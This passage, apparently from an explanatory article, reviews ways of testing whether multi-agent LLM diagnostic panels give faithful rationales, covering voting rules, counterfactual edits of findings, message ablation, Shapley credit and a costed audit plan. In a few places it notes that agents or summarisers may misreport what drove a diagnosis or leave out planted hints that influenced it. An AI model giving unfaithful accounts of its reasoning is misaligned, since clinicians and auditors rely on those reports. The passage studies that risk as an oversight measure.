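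The protocol is more useful for report fidelity. Among the 50 correctly answered MedQA questions with the lowest alignment, Wang and Yang found contradictory premises in 12 under the protocol and in 2 under ordinary debate. They think the format exposes contradictions that vague prose hides, which is plausible. If one agent justifies atropine with "blocks M2 receptors" and another with "stimulates beta-1 receptors", a clinician can see the conflict at once and check whether the summary mentions it.

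Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, have the specialists vote. Their system, CAMP, starts with an agent in the role of attending physician, which accepts or rejects each diagnosis on a list of candidates and then picks three specialists for the case. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse every candidate, or stays neutral, and adds a quotation from the record, a confidence score and a reason. Ordinary software then applies fixed rules:

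| Votes on a candidate diagnosis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two or three keep, none refuse | Accepted |
| Two or three refuse, none keep | Rejected |
| Two or three neutral, no conflict | The attending agent's initial judgment stands |
| At least one keep and one refuse | The attending agent reads every vote and reason, then decides |

In the top two rows, a fixed rule turns the votes into a diagnosis, so a developer can work out message influence without rerunning anything. If two specialists vote to keep embolism and the third is neutral, both votes were needed to trigger the rule. If all three vote to keep it, any one of them could have abstained without changing the result.

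The woman's case would fall in the last row, because the cardiology agent at first favours a heart attack. In that row, a language model weighs the arguments, and its written reasons need the same tests as any other rationale. In one of the paper's examples, two specialists rejected mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, partly because the patient had no abscess. An infectious disease agent kept the diagnosis because of redness and swelling, and the attending agent correctly sided with this minority view. Rerunning the attending agent's decision without the infectious disease opinion would show whether that opinion changed the outcome.

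Software can easily verify the quotations by searching the record for them, but a genuine quotation shows only that the finding is in the record, not that it led to the vote. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the quoted findings influenced the votes. On 2,000 hospital records, CAMP's F1 score was 87.5 out of 100 with Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 78.7 for a single agent. With the newer GPT-5.4, the gap was much smaller (91.3 against 90.0). They warn against mistaking the apparent interpretability of the votes for clinical validity.

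### Testing findings during the discussion

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to building a faithfulness test into the tool itself. Its specialist agents edit the findings that support each possible diagnosis by negating, removing, replacing, weakening or intensifying a finding, or by inserting a new one. The model then diagnoses the edited case, and the agents see how the answer and its probability changed. For example, the respiratory agent might learn that the probability of embolism drops from 80% to 50% without the surgery but barely changes without the fast pulse.

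They call their measure the Counterfactual Probability Gap:

gap = | *P*(original diagnosis, given the original case) − *P*(new diagnosis, given the edited case) |

As written, this formula can compare the probabilities of two different diagnoses. If deleting a finding changes the answer from embolism at 80% to heart attack at 80%, the gap is zero, even though the finding determined the answer. The system partly corrects for this by also scoring how different the two diagnoses are when it chooses which edits to show the agents.

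The gap can also be large when it shouldn't be. In one of the paper's examples, a man has a brain haemorrhage and fluid in his lungs. An edit changed the model's diagnosis from a transfusion reaction, at a probability of 0.000, to acute respiratory distress syndrome, at 0.404. In its notes, the agent called the edited findings important evidence, although the model had given the transfusion reaction almost no probability before the edit. It would be better to track the probability of the same diagnosis in both versions.

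When the edits left the diagnosis unchanged, they still lowered its probability 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. You et al. conclude that the agents had identified critical findings, but supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with edits to irrelevant findings. Removing case editing from the system lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, but the test had only 30 cases, so the difference is six patients.

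Two physicians who co-wrote the paper also compared 12 pairs of explanations, each with one from this system and one from a single model's chain of thought. They trusted the system's explanation more in 67% of their judgments and the single model's in 17%. This small test measures plausibility, and it can't isolate the effect of case editing because the system also had several specialists and rounds of discussion that the single model lacked.

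Even so, the design can provide evidence of own-answer faithfulness, because an agent can base its claim that a finding matters on an actual rerun. It doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since the agent may misreport the result or later change its answer for another reason. The edits also test only the specialists' predictions, not the final agent's decision. The method needs the model's probabilities, which many closed models don't provide, but a developer could instead estimate them by counting answers over repeated runs.

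### Separate data and outside evidence

*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, a system whose specialists differ in more than their prompts. One small model reads heart tracings, another reads heart ultrasound reports, and each writes a finding. GPT-4o combines the findings with the patient's history. According to the paper's equations, GPT-4o receives the specialists' text but not the tracing, so any detail of the tracing that the final report gets right almost certainly came from the tracing specialist.

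Wang and colleagues also tested whether the messages passed to GPT-4o influence its decisions. The software weights each specialist's finding by that model's confidence and by how far the two findings disagree, and GPT-4o receives the weights along with the findings. When the researchers swapped the two weights and changed nothing else, the average AUROC (the chance that the tool ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it) fell from 0.798 to 0.758, so GPT-4o's decisions depend on the weights. Most of the drop came from one of the three tasks, predicting hospital admission.

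HetMedAgent's coherence score compares each step of GPT-4o's written reasoning with the next and averages how similar they are in meaning. A chain that repeated "her oxygen is low" three times would therefore get a perfect score, while a better argument that went from low oxygen to recent surgery to a clot would score lower. The score did help the system decide which cases to send to a clinician, but it can't show whether the reasoning produced the decision.

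Other designs bring in evidence from outside the patient's record. *MedCoRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for liver disease that lists up to four possible diagnoses, then retrieves guideline passages and knowledge-graph links for each. In complex cases, specialist agents support, oppose or stay neutral on each diagnosis, and must link their reasons to specific retrieved items. If more than half of them judge the evidence insufficient, the system searches again.

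MedCoRAG's F1 score fell from 79.1 to 69.7 without the specialists' deliberation and to 73.4 without the guidelines, so both evidently affect a good number of diagnoses. However, the system retrieves guidelines only after it has listed the candidate diagnoses. A cited guideline might therefore explain why one candidate beat another, but not how either got onto the list. Li and colleagues also report better interpretability, but the F1 scores measure only the diagnosis. To test a citation, they could replace the cited passage with one about another disease and see whether the answer changes.

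Another proposal is software that summarises the agents' reasoning for the clinician as they write it, which could spare her from reading thousands of words. But the summaries may misreport a transcript that is itself unfaithful, so an evaluator would have to check them as well as the transcript.

### Examples, prompts and training

Developers can also try to make each agent's rationale more faithful. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this, using three models and 20 medical exam questions. They measured faithfulness with Matton and colleagues' score, which is higher when a model's explanations cite the facts that most affect its answers.

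| | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.169 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| With three worked examples | 0.205 | 0.146 | 0.143 |
| With ten worked examples | 0.206 | 0.153 | 0.282 |
| Answer first, explanation afterwards | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.418 |
| Key facts hidden until requested | 0.175 | 0.120 | 0.253 |

The paper concludes that the number and quality of examples significantly affect faithfulness, but its figures are too uncertain to support that. GPT-4.1-mini's score without examples has a 90% interval from −0.11 to 0.47, and only two of the 18 medical scores in the main comparison have intervals that exclude zero. No method was best for all three models, and explaining the answer afterwards gave Llama 8B its highest score and GPT-4.1-mini its lowest.

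Training the Llama models to follow instructions raised their scores from 0.084 to 0.217 (70B) and from 0.019 to 0.286 (8B). The intervals again overlap, and McMillan and colleagues suggest that the trained models may just follow the test's instructions more consistently. Their advice to test faithfulness separately from accuracy, and to retest when the prompt changes, is still sound.

Hiding key facts from the model deserves more attention than its scores suggest. The software replaces the facts with placeholders such as "[Location]", the model requests the ones it needs, and it then answers with only those revealed. If the nurse's "query PE" stayed hidden, it could not influence the answer, whereas an ordinary rationale can omit a fact that did. The model may still request facts it doesn't use, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 86% with this method, compared with 92% for ordinary step-by-step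 reasoning.

### Removing one agent or one message

An auditor can remove single messages as well as whole agents, as in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The researchers block the message from one agent to another, keep the agents, prompts, settings and other messages the same, and rerun the system:

contribution of a message = score with the message − score without it

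On most of their tasks, the score depends on whether the final answer is correct. They also run each version five times to see whether the answer becomes less stable. For example, the full system might diagnose embolism in all five runs, but with the haematology agent's message blocked, it might diagnose embolism in three runs and heart attack in two. The message would then have made the answer more stable, even though embolism is still the most common answer without it.

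The researchers then trained a program to predict which messages are needed to answer a new question. In tests with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, coding and general-knowledge questions, following its predictions cut the text that the models processed by 20% to 26% and slightly raised average accuracy, so many of the messages were dispensable. The tests didn't include clinical cases. The program also only predicts a message's importance, so it can't replace a rerun when someone asks what decided a particular diagnosis.

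An auditor would also need a different score, preferably one that counts any change in the diagnosis. The researchers set negative contributions to zero to keep the helpful messages, but a clinician needs to know if a message turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one. A score based on correctness also misses a change from one wrong diagnosis to another.

The result also depends on what replaces the agent. *Agents that Matter* (2026) found that removing an agent reduced success in 91% of its comparisons, while changing the agent's underlying model usually made little difference. In a diagnostic panel, deleting the respiratory opinion tests whether that opinion mattered, while giving the same agent a general doctor's prompt tests whether its specialty did. A developer who advertises specialist reasoning should run both tests.

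Removing one agent at a time fails to measure each agent's contribution when agents can stand in for each other. Deleting one finding has the same problem when another finding is enough on its own. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), any one of three agents can earn the full score of 14 alone. Removing a single agent doesn't change the score, so each appears to contribute nothing. The Shapley value gives each agent a third of the score, about 4.7.

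### Dividing the credit

To calculate Shapley values for a panel of *n* specialists, a tester runs the tool with every possible group of them. Let *v*(*S*) be the result when only the specialists in group *S* take part. Agent *i*'s share is:

*φᵢ* = sum, over every group *S* without *i*, of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The second bracket is what agent *i* adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which that group, and no other agent, comes before agent *i*.

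Suppose the tool diagnoses embolism in the breathless woman only if the haematology agent and at least one of the other two take part. Let *v* be 1 for embolism and 0 for any other diagnosis. With three agents, there are six orders in which to add them:

| Order of adding the agents | Agent whose arrival changes the diagnosis to embolism |
|---|---|
| Haematology, cardiology, respiratory | Cardiology |
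| Haematology, respiratory, cardiology | Respiratory |
| Cardiology, haematology, respiratory | Haematology |
| Cardiology, respiratory, haematology | Haematology |
| Respiratory, haematology, cardiology | Haematology |
| Respiratory, cardiology, haematology | Haematology |

Haematology gets 4/6, or 2/3, of the credit, and cardiology and respiratory medicine get 1/6 each. Removing one agent at a time would have given haematology all the credit, because cardiology and respiratory medicine can replace each other.

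The shares don't fully describe how the agents interact. As *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains, one fixed number per agent can't reproduce the result of every group. For example, haematology's share of 2/3 doesn't show that it achieves nothing alone. Developers should therefore publish the results for the groups as well as the shares.

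Shapley shares always add up to the result with all the specialists minus the result with none. In this example, that is 1 − 0 = 1. If the synthesiser diagnoses embolism from the woman's record without any specialists, the total becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The panel as a whole then contributed nothing to the choice of diagnosis, however good its rationales are.

A total of zero can also hide influences that cancel out. Suppose the cardiology opinion alone would lead the synthesiser to diagnose a heart attack, while every other combination, including no specialists at all, gives embolism. Cardiology's share is then −1/3 and the other two get +1/6 each. These sum to zero, even though adding either of the other opinions prevents the error that cardiology's alone would cause.

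The same calculation works for average performance. HetMedAgent's average AUROC was 0.671 with neither specialist, 0.752 with the ultrasound specialist, 0.734 with the tracing specialist and 0.798 with both:

ultrasound = ½ × [(0.752 − 0.671) + (0.798 − 0.734)] = 0.0725

tracing = ½ × [(0.734 − 0.671) + (0.798 − 0.752)] = 0.0545

On average across 613 cases, both specialists helped, and the ultrasound specialist helped somewhat more. These averages can't show which specialist decided any one patient's result.

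### An audit for one tool

Suppose a developer wants to audit the tool used in the woman's case. The tool has three specialists, one round of discussion and a synthesiser. The developer collects 100 test cases, including some that the tool gets wrong. Before the first run, clinicians choose which findings to edit and decide which edits ought to change the diagnosis. The developer then runs every version of each case five times, because the tool's answers vary by chance.

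| Step | Versions of each case | Runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tool, unaltered | 1 | 5 |
| No specialists | 1 | 5 |
| One specialist removed | 3 | 15 |
| Two specialists removed | 3 | 15 |
| One finding edited | 6 | 30 |
| Several findings edited together | 3 | 15 |
| Harmless edit, such as a reworded sentence | 1 | 5 |
| Planted hint | 2 | 10 |
| Summary compared with transcript | None (uses the unaltered runs) | 0 |
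| **Total** | **20** | **100** |

The audit takes 10,000 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o costs about one cent per case in HetMedAgent. A panel that writes more might cost ten cents per run, or $1,000 for the audit. The clinicians' time would probably cost more. At 45 minutes per case, they would spend 75 hours. For a panel of ten specialists, testing every combination would take 5,120 runs per case, so the developer would have to estimate the shares from a random sample of orders.

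If the tool gives the same diagnosis in all five unaltered runs for 90 of the 100 cases, the developer can claim that level of consistency. She should count a later change as an effect of an alteration only if it exceeds the variation among these runs.

**No specialists.** She rewords the synthesiser's prompt so that it no longer refers to specialists' opinions. If the most common diagnosis changes in 12 of the 100 test cases, she can claim that the panel changed the diagnosis in 12% of them. In the other 88, the tool reached the same diagnosis without the panel, so its reports shouldn't present the specialists' opinions as necessary to the result.

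She leaves each specialist out from the start so that it can't affect the final diagnosis by persuading another agent. Together with the unaltered runs and those without specialists, these runs cover all eight possible groups, which is enough to calculate the shares. They can support a statement such as "Without the haematology agent, the tool would have diagnosed a heart attack", but not "The haematology agent recognised the importance of the surgery", which is a claim about the agent's own reasons.

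**Edited findings.** At least two of the six single edits should target findings that the report doesn't cite, since uncited findings may also affect the diagnosis. The joint edits change findings that can replace each other, such as low oxygen and a fast pulse. Suppose editing cited findings changes the diagnosis in 70% of the cases where the clinicians expected a change, and harmless edits change it in 4%. The developer can then claim that the cited findings usually affect the diagnosis, but not that the report lists every finding that does. To make a similar claim about one specialist's rationale, she has to test whether the edits change that specialist's first answer, given before the discussion.

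Two **planted hints** point to a wrong diagnosis. One goes into the shared record, like the nurse's note, and the other into a single specialist's prompt. If a hint changes the diagnosis in 30 cases and the final report mentions it in 24, the developer can claim an acknowledgement rate of 80% for that kind of hint. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 91%.

Two readers independently check each summary against the transcript to see whether it correctly reports each specialist's first and last answers, any disagreement, and any reasons that contradict each other. If a summary attributes the diagnosis to one specialist's opinion, the readers also look at runs without that specialist. If the diagnosis stays the same, the audit doesn't support that attribution. If the readers find no errors in 100 summaries, the developer can claim only that the summaries report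 the discussion accurately, and the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

These claims apply only to the version she tested. A new underlying model or a reworded prompt could change any of the results, so she should repeat at least part of the audit after each update. Repeating it on twenty cases would take 2,000 runs and should reveal a large shift, such as a stronger synthesiser that no longer relies on the panel.
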